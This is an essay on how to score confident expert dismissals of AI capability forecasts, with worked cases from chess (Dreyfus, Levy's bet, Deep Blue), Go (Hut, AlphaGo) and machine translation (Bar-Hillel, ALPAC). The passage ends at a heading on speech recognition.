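# The track record of confident expert dismissals of AI capability forecasts

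## What counts as a confident dismissal and how to score one

Since the first electronic computers, scientists, philosophers and other specialists have publicly claimed that machines would never do some particular thing, or would not do it for a very long time. Machines have since done many of those things, but not all, and many promises that machines would soon do something have failed too. People now cite the failed denials as a reason to discount experts who doubt the dangers of advanced AI. Whether the history supports this depends on what the experts actually claimed and how often such claims turned out wrong.

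Driving in traffic is one example. In a 2004 book about which work computers would leave to people, the labor economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane wrote that a driver turning left against oncoming traffic has so much to take into account that "it is hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" behind the maneuver. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) quoted that sentence alongside Google's October 2010 announcement that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. Popular Science's *Left turns are hard for self-driving cars and people alike* describes how Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, trained its cars to make this turn. By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, as Sataua reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

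### Three kinds of dismissal

A capability forecast is a claim about whether or when AI systems will be able to do a stated task. A dismissal is an expert's statement that AI will never do the task, or will not do it within a stated time. A dismissal is confident if the expert gives AI almost no chance of doing so, either with an unqualified "never" or with a probability of a few percent.

General doubt about AI does not count as a confident dismissal. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a study of long-range predictions about technology, separates weak skeptics, who dispute the speed of progress, from strong skeptics such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, who think that such predictions mean little or deserve low priority. A weak skeptic who names a task and a date has made a dismissal that can be scored, but a strong skeptic has declined to make a forecast.

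The left turn, worded three ways, shows how much the evidence needed for a refutation can vary:

- "No machine could ever turn left across oncoming traffic." This is an in-principle dismissal. One machine that makes the turn refutes it, by any method and in any year.
- "Nobody will get a machine to turn left across traffic by writing down the rules that drivers follow." This is a method-bound dismissal, which says that a given technique will never do the task. A car that makes the turn is not enough to refute it. Someone has to look inside and show that hand-written rules do the work, and a car that learned from recorded driving leaves the claim untouched.
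- "No machine will turn left across oncoming traffic before 2015." This is a dated dismissal. A first success in 2016 would leave it correct.

Waiting can prove a dismissal right only if it sets a deadline. A commenter on *AI prediction case study 2*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, noted that "never" is testable but "ever" is not. One event can refute a "never", while the claim that machines will do something some day survives any number of years in which they do not. Only a proof can vindicate a claim that machines cannot do something in principle, and mathematics has a few such proofs. In a 1950 essay, the British mathematician Alan Turing discussed one showing that any given machine must get some yes-or-no questions about other machines' behavior wrong or fail to answer them. He accepted the result but replied that nobody had shown human minds to be free of the same limit.

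Levy and Murnane defined "rules" broadly, so their claim is less method-bound than it looks. In *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands* (2005), a paper adapted from the book, they wrote that a computer can take over a task if people can put the information into a form it can use and express the processing in rules. The rules may be deductive (logical steps) or inductive (equations with parameters estimated from past cases, among which they list neural nets). They placed the left turn in a class of tasks that "at least today" fit neither description, so their claim covered learning systems as well as hand-written programs. It was also more cautious than its retellings. Frey and Osborne reported it as the assertion that driving in traffic is "insusceptible to automation", and MIT News ran a headline to the effect that computers would not replace human problem solving.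 The 2005 wording was fair at the time, but the expectation behind "hard to imagine", that the rules would stay out of reach, turned out to be wrong.

### Who counts as an expert

The word "expert" covers people who build AI systems, people who have mastered the human skill in question, philosophers, and commentators respected in another field. Turing and Braithwaite's *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), the earliest known recorded discussion of AI, already included a mix of these groups. The mathematicians Turing and Max Newman talked at the BBC with the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson.

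People who dismiss AI forecasts draw on different kinds of knowledge. Someone who builds AI systems knows where present methods fail, but not what somebody will invent next. A surgeon or a chess master knows how hard a task is for a person, which is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. A philosopher usually offers an argument that readers can check without trusting the philosopher's experience. Commentators mostly rely on what others have told them; the 1997 remark that Go might take computers a hundred years came from an astrophysicist who liked the game. The economists Levy and Murnane warned readers that their grasp of cognitive psychology was "crude". A builder's failed dismissal is much stronger evidence than an economist's about how well AI researchers know their own field, so a list that pools the two will mislead anyone who wants to know how far to trust AI researchers.

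It is not entirely clear whether expertise helps at all. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) sorted predictions by type and by the kind of argument behind them, examined five famous cases, and found experts overconfident in general. An earlier, often repeated result, that AI experts' predictions look just like those of non-experts, should be dropped because Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a spreadsheet mistake, and the two researchers responsible agreed. Caution is still warranted because expert intuition tends to be good where tasks repeat and give feedback, and AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* places AI forecasting in several of the classes where experts predict badly.

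### Four verdicts

Scoring a dismissal requires a resolution criterion, an observable event that settles whether the forecast came true. Each case then gets one of four verdicts.

- Refuted: the event happened, by the stated method and before the stated date if the dismissal had them.
- Held: the deadline passed without the event, or a proof rules the event out.
- Open: the event has not happened and there is still time for it. A "never" without a proof stays here indefinitely.
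- Not scorable: no observation could settle the claim, or fair readings of it lead to opposite verdicts.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) is still unresolved, but it is a model of how to write a dismissal because its title gives a probability and a deadline. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do.) In a 1949 lecture, the neurosurgeon Jefferson refused to grant that a machine equals a brain until one could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". This statement, his best known, can't be scored because there is no agreed way to check whether a machine has feelings.

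The fair way to score a vague claim is to use the most modest reading that its words and context support. If the task or the date is still too loose to give one answer, the claim is not scorable. For example, after quoting Levy and Murnane's mistake, Frey and Osborne predicted that legal writing and truck driving would "soon" be automated while persuading would not. A persuasive machine would have refuted that prediction in 2014 but not in 2060, and their sentence gives no cutoff date. The rule is lenient toward careful hedgers, but that seems a smaller fault than marking people wrong for things they never said.

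People also change the criteria after the fact. A forecast should be scored against the test the expert stated or plainly implied at the time. A stricter test that appears once a machine has passed, or a looser one that an enthusiast proposes later, is a new forecast with a new date. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that what Waymo does "is not autonomous driving", because remote staff can step in when a car meets a problem. California barred the cars from freeways in November 2026 after several had driven into a construction closure. Both facts are relevant to the claim that cars will never drive everywhere without human help, which is still open, but they do not change the score for Levy and Murnane's claim about left turns on ordinary streets. Their example was a truck driver, but their reasons also apply to cars because they concerned perception and judgment.

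### Scoring a probability

A verdict alone does not distinguish an expert who gave an event a 40% chance from one who gave it 1%. Two measures capture the difference. One is the Brier score, the squared gap (p − x)² between the stated probability p and the outcome x, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). His version adds up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, so for a yes-or-no event it runs from 0 to 2 and is double the score used here.

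The other measure is surprise, in bits. It equals −log₂ of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. One bit is the surprise of seeing a fair coin land heads.

Suppose an expert gives a machine a 2% chance of doing something and the machine does it. The expert's Brier score is (0.02 − 1)² = 0.96, close to the worst possible score of 1. The surprise is log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, comparable to calling a coin toss wrong between five and six times in a row. An expert who had said 50% would have a Brier score of 0.25 and a surprise of 1 bit.

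| Stated chance | Brier if it happens | Surprise if it happens | Brier if it does not | Surprise if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 bit | 0.25 | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.81 | 3.3 bits | 0.01 | 0.15 bits |
| 2% | 0.96 | 5.6 bits | 0.0004 | 0.03 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 10 bits | 0.000001 | 0.001 bits |
| 0% ("never") | 1 | infinite | 0 | 0 |

The Brier score is almost the same for a forecast of 2% as for "never". Surprise, the negative log of the probability given to what happened, differs much more between the two. It is infinite when a literal "never" turns out to be wrong, which is one reason to ask whether the speaker meant it literally.

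Both measures reward forecasters for stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is p but announces q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², or (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term doesn't depend on q, and the first is zero only when q equals p. Brier remarked that a forecaster is "fooling nobody but himself" if he states only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

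One failure is weak evidence about a forecaster. Someone who always answers 2% does better than someone who always answers 50% on the Brier score if fewer than 26% of the events happen, and on surprise if fewer than about 17% do. To judge a habit of confident dismissal, we need all of the person's forecasts, including the unremarkable ones that came out right.

### Calibration, and why dismissals fail together

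Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Brier checked the calibration of 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained half the time. They could tell wetter days from drier ones, but the probabilities they gave were too high.

The same check works on dismissals. If experts make 20 independent dismissals, each with 95% confidence, on average 20 × 0.05 = 1 should fail. Two or more would fail about 26% of the time and three or more about 8%, so neither result would prove much. Five or more should fail only about 0.3% of the time, so finding five failures would be good grounds for saying the experts were overconfident.

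That figure depends heavily on the dismissals being independent, and real ones are not. Levy and Murnane used one premise, that people cannot put certain skills into rules, to rule out computers making the left turn, writing a convincing legal brief, threading a stent through an artery, or making sense of an unfamiliar room as a janitor can. If that premise is false, all of these dismissals are in doubt. Suppose the 20 dismissals fall into four groups of five, each group resting on a single premise that is 95% likely to be true. The expected number of failures is still one, but the chance of five or more is now 1 − 0.95⁴, about 19%, so five failures are only weak evidence. A list of famous failures is also biased, because whoever compiled it chose dismissals that had failed.

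Experts also share their evidence, since they have all looked at the same machines. Turing saw this in his 1950 essay, where he collected what he called "arguments from various disabilities". People who argue this way grant that machines can do everything mentioned so far, but say that no one will ever make a machine do X. His examples of X included being kind, having a sense of humor, telling right from wrong, making mistakes, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, using words properly, and doing something really new. An observer could check some of these, but others, such as enjoying strawberries and cream, have no criterion and could not be scored today.

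Turing observed that people seldom offered support for such statements, and he proposed that they rest on induction, mostly unconscious. A person has seen thousands of machines, all ugly, each built for one narrow purpose and useless for a slightly different one, and concludes that machines are like that by nature. Turing compared this to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly. The sample was also about to go out of date. He thought many of the limits came from small storage, and machines that could store even a thousand digits had been very rare until shortly before he wrote. Levy and Murnane may have been in a similar position 55 years later. Their main example of a rule learned from data was a mortgage-scoring formula with fourteen inputs, which is far simpler than what driving through a busy junction requires.

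Turing also noticed the moving criterion. He found that describing how a machine could do one of the things it supposedly could not do made little impression, because listeners then thought the method "rather base".

Turing returned to the subject in a 1951 BBC radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, where he said it was customary to offer listeners "a grain of comfort" by naming a human trait that no machine could ever imitate, such as writing good English. He could offer none, because he believed that "no such bounds can be set". That opinion concerned what is possible and gave no dates. He also said he fully agreed with what he considered the wisest objection to calling computers brains, which was that they might be programmed to behave like brains, but nobody yet knew how.

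## Chess and Go

Expert dismissals are easiest to check in board games, because a game between a person and a machine ends in a result. Several kinds of expert also made forecasts about chess and Go over half a century. A computer beat the world chess champion in a match in 1997, and another beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016.

### Dreyfus and Mac Hack

The most disputed chess dismissal came from Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT. His 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, criticized AI research in general and used chess as a main example. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years. Dreyfus contrasted this prediction with the programs of the day, one of which had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. He wrote, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess."

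Dreyfus argued that good players first "zero in" on the part of the board worth analyzing, then "count out", working through moves and replies one by one. His evidence came from a player whom Simon had recorded thinking aloud. The player noticed that an enemy rook was undefended before starting to calculate. People consider fewer than 100 positions per move, so Dreyfus thought the player could not have found the rook by checking every piece in turn. He concluded that cues from the whole board, at the edge of awareness, must have drawn the player's attention to it.

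A computer could only work through possible continuations one by one, and their number grows exponentially with each move ahead. Programmers therefore needed rules for discarding unpromising moves and judging the positions that remained. Dreyfus argued that such rules would be circular. Whether a piece is in danger depends on who is attacking and whether a forced mate is possible, and those questions depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. A program has to define "danger", although a person can leave it as vague as the situation allows.

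He put chess and Go in a class of activities he considered "amenable to only a small extent" to digital computers. He wrote that significant developments there "must await computers of an entirely different sort", of which the human brain was the only known example.

In 1967 Dreyfus lost a chess game to Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. The AI researcher Seymour Papert had arranged the game. The result is little evidence of the program's strength, because Dreyfus was a weak player. A chess coach who went through the moves in *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017) rated him a beginner. Tournaments are a better guide to the program's strength. According to ChessBase, Mac Hack won a prize for low-rated players in 1967 and reached the level of a local club player.

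The newsletter SIGART then printed the game with a single comment, Dreyfus's own statement that no chess program can play even amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the state of programs in 1965, not making a prediction. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, challenged this defense. "No program can" may mean that no such program exists or that none could exist, and Papert doubted that Dreyfus would have written the sentence had he known a strong program was about to appear. He also asked whether Mac Hack counted as a "significant development". He argued that if it did, Dreyfus's method had misled him. If it did not, the limit Dreyfus had announced might lie above most people's ability, in which case researchers who hoped to match ordinary human skill were not deluding themselves.

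Dreyfus was right about the sentence, which in context is a status report. It is a harsh one, since four pages earlier he had quoted a description of two "passable amateur games" by a 1957 program. But his claim about computers of a different sort is a forecast, and it covers chess. It is a method-bound dismissal because it rules out digital computers. Popular retellings mostly attack him for something else. *MacHack Attack* and a history on the anthropology blog CASTAC say he asserted that no program could beat a child, when he had reported one game that one program lost.

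Dreyfus repeated the forecast after his defeat. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he wrote that Mac Hack seemed to have reached "a point of saturation", as one would expect given the limits of digital computers. He quoted the chess master Adriaan de Groot, who had said in 1964 that he did not have much hope for substantial improvement in chess programs. Dreyfus now described games like chess as reproducible in principle "but in fact intractable", though he conceded that how far rules of thumb could go was "an empirical question". He also wrote that in one difficult tournament position Mac Hack had examined 26,000 alternatives in fifteen minutes to find an excellent move, where a person would have looked at 100 or 200.

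### Levy's bet

David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, bet money on a narrower claim. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) describes how the bet began at a conference party in Edinburgh in August 1968. Levy had just won a friendly game against John McCarthy, a leading AI researcher at Stanford, who said a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 that McCarthy was wrong. McCarthy took half the bet, and their host, the AI researcher Donald Michie, took the other half. Papert and the computer scientist Ed Kozdrowicki joined later, according to the Chess Programming Wiki.

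An even-money bet shows only that each side thinks it is more likely to win, but the size of this one suggests Levy was much more confident than that. He recalled in *The History of Computer Chess Part 5 Levy's Bet* that he was earning £895 a year at the time.

David Levy won his bet in Toronto in August 1978, when he beat CHESS 4.7, the strongest program of the day, by 3½ points to 1½, according to Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence (14.03.1945)*. The program won one game and drew another, a closer result than he might have expected ten years earlier. Levy had seen programs improving before the match. In a passage quoted in the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, he wrote that until 1977 there had seemed no point in playing a formal match because no program was good enough.

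In a 1973 passage reproduced on the book-exchange site PaperBackSwap, Levy went further than the bet and wrote that he would still win if the period were extended by ten years. He was right, since the extra decade would have ended in August 1988, but the margin was small. *ComputerChess History* (Thompson, 1990) opens with Levy losing all four games of a match against a computer in London in December 1989, 16 months later. Levy was also "tempted to speculate" that no program would become an International Master, a title one step below grandmaster, before the turn of the century, and he thought that an electronic world champion "belongs only in the pages of a science fiction book". The chess federation does not give its titles to programs, but by the end of 1989 two machines had beaten grandmasters.

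Levy's record shows why the type of dismissal matters. With the same knowledge of chess and chess programs, he was right both times he gave a time limit and wrong when he speculated without one. A program took 21 years to beat him in a match, about twice as long as the AI researcher McCarthy had forecast.

### Deep Blue

In a list of ten questions and speculations about AI in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter asked whether any chess program would be able to beat everyone. He guessed that a program that strong would not be exclusively a chess player. It would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather discuss poetry. Hofstadter labeled this a speculation, so it was not a confident dismissal, but events could test the link he drew between chess and general intelligence.

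Experts were still divided in 1984, when a panel at a computing conference could not agree on whether a computer would ever defeat the top human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match. Kasparov had won their first match the year before.

Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second and scored them with fairly simple formulas that people had written. Such formulas give points for each piece (1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook, 9 for a queen) and adjust the total for factors such as the squares the pieces stand on and the safety of the king. The machine then chose the move that led to the best score it could force.

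Deep Blue's search was what Dreyfus called counting out, at a speed he had not considered. Papert had complained in 1968 that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the first decade, without asking what a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. Mac Hack examined 26,000 alternatives in fifteen minutes, or about 29 per second, so Deep Blue was roughly seven million times faster. Speed also weakened the argument about circular definitions. A program that looks far enough ahead does not need a perfect definition of danger, because its search will usually show an endangered piece being lost a few moves later.

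Dreyfus was right that people don't play chess this way, but his forecast about digital computers was wrong. Hofstadter's guess was also wrong, because Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess. Hofstadter acknowledged this after Kasparov lost a game to Deep Blue in 1996, telling The New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realized that it did not.

### Go in 1997

Less than three months after Deep Blue's victory, the science reporter George Johnson wrote about Go, which computers still played badly. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround territory and capture the other's stones. Johnson's New York Times article, *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997), is the source of the best-known Go dismissal: "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", or maybe even longer.

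The speaker, Piet Hut, was an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and a fan of Go, but not a Go programmer. Johnson also interviewed Go programmers, including David Fotland, a Hewlett-Packard engineer who had written The Many Faces of Go, one of the strongest programs. Fotland said brute-force search was "completely and utterly worthless for Go" and that a program would have to "play smart like a person". Johnson quoted no predicted date from him or any other programmer. The closest he came to a date was his own remark that Go programmers hoped a $1.4 million prize for beating a human champion, due to expire in 2000, would stay open for another century or two.

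The first of two reasons for the pessimism was the number of possible games. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position and a Go player about 200. Over fourteen moves, that gives about 4 × 10²¹ (35¹⁴) continuations in chess and 1.6 × 10³² (200¹⁴) in Go. Programs can skip most of these without missing anything, because once one reply refutes a move, the other replies no longer matter. That leaves 50 or 60 billion positions in chess, which Deep Blue could examine in four to five minutes. In Go it leaves about 10¹⁶, which would have taken a machine of the same speed a year and a half per move.

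Faster computers could be expected to shrink that gap, but the second reason, the difficulty of judging who is winning at the end of each line of search, would have remained. Counting pieces gives a rough answer in chess, but in Go every stone is alike, a single move can lead to the capture of the leader's largest group, and even the amount of territory each side holds is a poor guide. Strong players can sense whether a group of stones is "alive" (safe from capture) or "dead" (beyond saving), but nobody knew how to write down what they saw. Fotland had given his program about 1,100 patterns and 200 strategic notions such as "attack a weak group". Hut thought that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months.

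Johnson concluded that a computer victory over a human Go champion would be a sign that AI was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". Like Hofstadter with chess, he expected that machines would need something like general human intelligence to win.

### Two later forecasts and three matches

Around 2006 Go programs began to improve quickly through a method called Monte Carlo tree search. The program judges a position by playing many quick, partly random games from it to the end and counting how often each side wins, instead of by applying rules. It then spends more time on the moves that have done well so far. In about 2007 Scientific American's *Silicon Smackdown* reported that a new algorithm could beat strong human players.

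In 2007 Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had designed Deep Blue's chips, predicted in *IEEE Spectrum* that a Go machine would reach world-champion strength within ten years, using essentially the same brute-force analysis as Deep Blue. By 2014 Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone, one of the first to use Monte Carlo tree search, could beat a professional who gave it a four-stone head start. *Wired* asked Coulom when a machine would win without a head start. He said maybe ten years, and added that he did not like to make predictions.

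In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. DeepMind announced the result in January 2016, together with a match against Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest players in the world. Lee had studied the games against Fan, a much weaker professional, and predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. But AlphaGo had improved in the five months since those games, and in March 2016 it beat Lee 4–1. During that match China's Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, wrote that AlphaGo could not beat him. He lost to it 3–0 in May 2017.

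Lee's mistake was different from Hut's. He knew Go far better than anyone at DeepMind, and he had recent evidence, but it was about an earlier version of the program.

After Lee's defeat, Johnson went back to Hut for a follow-up article, which Deccan Herald reprinted. "I was way off, clearly, with my prediction," Hut replied. He could have defended his 1997 remark by pointing to the word "may" but didn't, so it is fair to count it as a failed forecast. Johnson withdrew his own test, no longer seeing a win at Go as a sign that AI was becoming as good as the real thing. In the same article, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that AlphaGo needed millions of examples and could not transfer what it had learned even to a similar game with different rules. Her description of its limits is fair, and it counts against the 1997 assumption that only a broadly intelligent machine could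 win.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

DeepMind described the program in the journal *Nature* in 2016. It used neural networks, which are mathematical functions that programmers tune on examples instead of writing rules.

1. **Learning which moves to consider.** DeepMind trained a "policy network" on about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs. Given a board, the network assigns each legal move a probability that a good player would choose it. On positions it had not seen, its first choice matched the human move 57% of the time.
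2. **Improving through self-play.** A copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of games.
3. **Learning who is ahead.** The improved copy then played millions of games against itself. DeepMind took one position from each, labeled it with the final result, and trained a "value network" to predict that result from the board alone. Using only one position per game mattered. When the researchers used whole games, in which neighboring positions are nearly identical and share a result, the network memorized games instead of learning to judge.
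4. **Searching.** During a match, AlphaGo explored possible continuations thousands of times before each move, using the networks to decide where to look and what to make of the positions it reached.

In the search, the program repeatedly followed the move with the highest value of Q + u. Q is the average result so far after that move, and u is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. If the network gives move A a probability of 40% and move B 4%, A's bonus is ten times as large at first. After nine tries of A and none of B, the bonuses are equal (0.40/10 = 0.04/1), and the search tries B unless A has been producing better results. The network's probabilities therefore guide the search at first, but the results can lead it to a different move.

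When a line of search reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's prediction of who would win with the result of one quick game played out to the end. It used this average to update the Q value, or estimated value, of every move along the line. When time ran out, it played the move it had tried most often. In its match against Fan Hui, it examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

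### Which premise failed

The pessimists of 1997 have so far been right that search alone would not be enough. No program has reached the top of Go by Deep Blue's method, although Hsu expected one to. In 2014, programs that relied on sampled games instead of learned evaluation still needed a head start against professionals. Learned judgment was not enough by itself either. In 2017 DeepMind reported on AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that had learned without any human games. Its network rated about 3,055 on the Elo scale alone and about 5,185 with search. A lead of 400 points on that scale means odds of about ten to one.

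The premise that a machine could not acquire a player's judgment of positions proved false. The programmers Johnson interviewed were trying to write that judgment down as patterns and concepts, and they were right that this was extremely hard. AlphaGo's designers never had to explain what makes a group of stones alive, because the value network learned to judge positions from the results of games. There was already a hint in 1997 that a program could learn such judgment. Gerald Tesauro at IBM had built TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself and could compete with the best human players.

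Go supports Dreyfus more than chess did, but only in his description of skill. Armstrong and colleagues call his criticism of AI "very prescient", and AlphaGo supports this in one respect. In 1972 he wrote that chess programs needed something like "the master's way of seeing the board as having promising and threatening areas". AlphaGo's policy network supplies roughly that for Go, and its tree search counts out possible moves. But AlphaGo ran on digital computers, which Dreyfus had said could not do this.

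Dreyfus and Hofstadter both assumed that championship chess required something close to human thought, and Hut and Johnson assumed much the same about Go, so their four failures are closer to one shared mistake than to four independent ones. The programmers' forecasts had smaller errors. Hsu was off by about a year and Coulom by eight, while Hut was off by at least eighty, but three forecasts are too few to show that programmers are generally better at forecasting.

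The table uses 1997 as the year computers succeeded at chess and 2016 for Go, except where a claim was about a particular player. Hsu and Coulom predicted success, so the last column gives the results of their forecasts in words.

| Claim | Type | Confidence | Deadline | Years until done | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus, 1965: no significant progress at games like chess on digital computers | Method-bound | High | None | 32 | Refuted |
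| Levy, 1968: no program will beat him in a match | Dated | High | 1978 | 21 | Held |
| Levy, 1973: he would still win with ten more years | Dated | High | 1988 | 16 | Held |
| Levy, 1973: an electronic world champion is science fiction | In-principle | Tentative | None | 24 | Refuted |
| Hofstadter, 1979: no unbeatable program will be only a chess player | In-principle | Tentative | None | 18 | Refuted |
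| Hut, 1997: a hundred years or more for Go | Dated | Hedged | About 2097 | 19 | Refuted |
| Fotland, 1997: brute-force search is worthless for Go | Method-bound | High | None | Not done | Open |
| Hsu, 2007: champion-level Go by brute force | Forecast of success | Fairly high | 2017 | 9 | Right date, wrong method |
| Coulom, 2014: a win at Go without a head start in maybe ten years | Forecast of success | Tentative | About 2024 | 2 | Came true early |
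| Lee Sedol, 2016: he will win 5–0 or 4–1 | Dated | High | March 2016 | Under 1 | Refuted |
| Ke Jie, 2016: AlphaGo cannot beat him | No deadline | High | None | 1 | Refuted |

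## Machine translation and speech recognition

Expert dismissals are harder to score for language than for chess or Go, because a translation that satisfies one reader may be useless to another. Whether a dismissal was right often depends on how good the expert thought a machine had to be. The most famous dismissal, however, included its own test, a single English sentence.

### The box in the pen

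The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel worked on machine translation at MIT before he turned against the field's main goal, which he called fully automatic high quality translation. He meant translation that matches a qualified human translator's without human correction. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) presents a short story in which a boy named John looks for his toy box and finds it, followed by the sentence "The box was in the pen." If "pen" can mean only a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, every reader picks the enclosure. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do the same.

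His argument had five steps:

1. To translate the sentence, a machine must choose between the two meanings, because other languages use different words for them.
2. The surrounding words do not settle the choice. The mathematician Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped start the field, had suggested looking at enough words on either side of an ambiguous one. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers. A program that links "pen" with "inkstand" gets "The pen was in the inkstand" right and "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong.
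3. Readers choose correctly because they know how big things are. A toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen.
4. To give a machine all such knowledge, people would have to supply it with a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, an idea he called "utterly chimerical".
5. Sentences like this turn up at least occasionally, so a machine will need a human editor if its translations are to be as good as a person's.

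The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. Bar-Hillel defended it by pointing out that someone who knows a room has exactly eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on forever. People don't store all these facts but infer them when needed. He granted that a machine could conceivably make the same inferences, but said that nobody had seriously proposed a way to make it do so in the same circumstances as a person.

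Bar-Hillel also thought his colleagues overestimated their progress. A Russian sentence of twenty words might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings. A program that leaves only four words undecided, with three choices each, cuts this to 81 (3⁴), which looks like most of the job. Bar-Hillel estimated that existing methods left at least five or six words undecided. He expected the last part of the work to take many times the effort of the first, and a few percent to stay out of reach for good.

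The paper therefore contains two dismissals. The first, "no imaginable program", rules out success in principle, but for one sentence. Elsewhere Bar-Hillel wrote only that high-quality automatic translation was out of the question "for the foreseeable future". He advised building systems that share the work with people. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), the survey to which he attached the argument, he thought such systems attainable soon and criticized his colleagues for overestimating statistics.

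Bar-Hillel had grown more pessimistic over the years. In an earlier article, which TIME's *Science* column summarized, he gave up on machine translation of literature but still hoped it would work for technical prose. In Bar-Hillel (1962), he wrote that it seemed "quite certain" to him and a growing minority that unaided machines would never come close to matching qualified translators, even on scientific texts.

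### What ALPAC concluded

Anthony Oettinger, a translation researcher at Harvard, came to share these doubts. Oettinger (1963) wrote that he agreed with the main outlines of Bar-Hillel's critique. He then joined the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, which the US National Academy of Sciences formed in 1964 to advise the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation. John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, chaired the committee.

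ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) compared machine translation with the alternatives the government already had. On quality, it cited a reading test with Russian physics texts. People who read raw machine output took 21% longer than people who read human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Even after editors had corrected the output, comprehension was 13% lower. Samples from an article on space biology show why machine output was harder to understand. One system wrote "cages of different fabrics" where the author meant cells of different tissues. Russian uses one word for "cell" and "cage" and another for "tissue" and "fabric", so this error is a real example of Bar-Hillel's problem.

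Machine translation did not save money either. The Air Force's system cost about $36 per 1,000 Russian words, including human editing, while outside translators charged $33. A government service that used freelancers charged $16 per 1,000 English words. It also promised 50 pages in 15 days, while the Air Force system took 109 days on average to deliver a document.

The committee also found no shortage of translators. The freelance service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in a typical month. All government translation cost roughly $13 million a year, and over a decade the government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, thought that $12–13 million was closer to the true amount for American translation research, because the $20 million included computer equipment, foreign projects and the committee's own costs.

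ALPAC wrote that nobody could guarantee that machine translation would not arrive "suddenly or at least quickly", but that this was "very unlikely". People often misremember the committee as having declared machine translation impossible. It printed a letter from Victor Yngve of MIT, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical, though he would not guess when. It also recommended funding computational linguistics as a science, including experiments in translation. Pierce suggested $2.5 million to $3 million a year for this.

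ALPAC's influential report rested on narrow evidence. Hutchins points out that the committee considered only the US government's need for translations from Russian and ignored what international business might want. It also compared general-purpose systems, two of them still prototypes, with a 1954 demonstration program whose output naturally read better because its builders had designed it for a small set of sentences. Still, Hutchins agrees that the translations of the 1960s were poor and did not justify the money spent.

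According to Hutchins, the report ended substantial US funding for about twenty years. The cut was not total, since work continued at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. Some other projects had ended before ALPAC reported. Nelson (1967) counted only a small number of American institutions still at work. A pessimistic forecast can come true because funders act on it, so the slow American progress of the following years supports ALPAC's judgment less than it seems to.

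### Pierce's letter on speech

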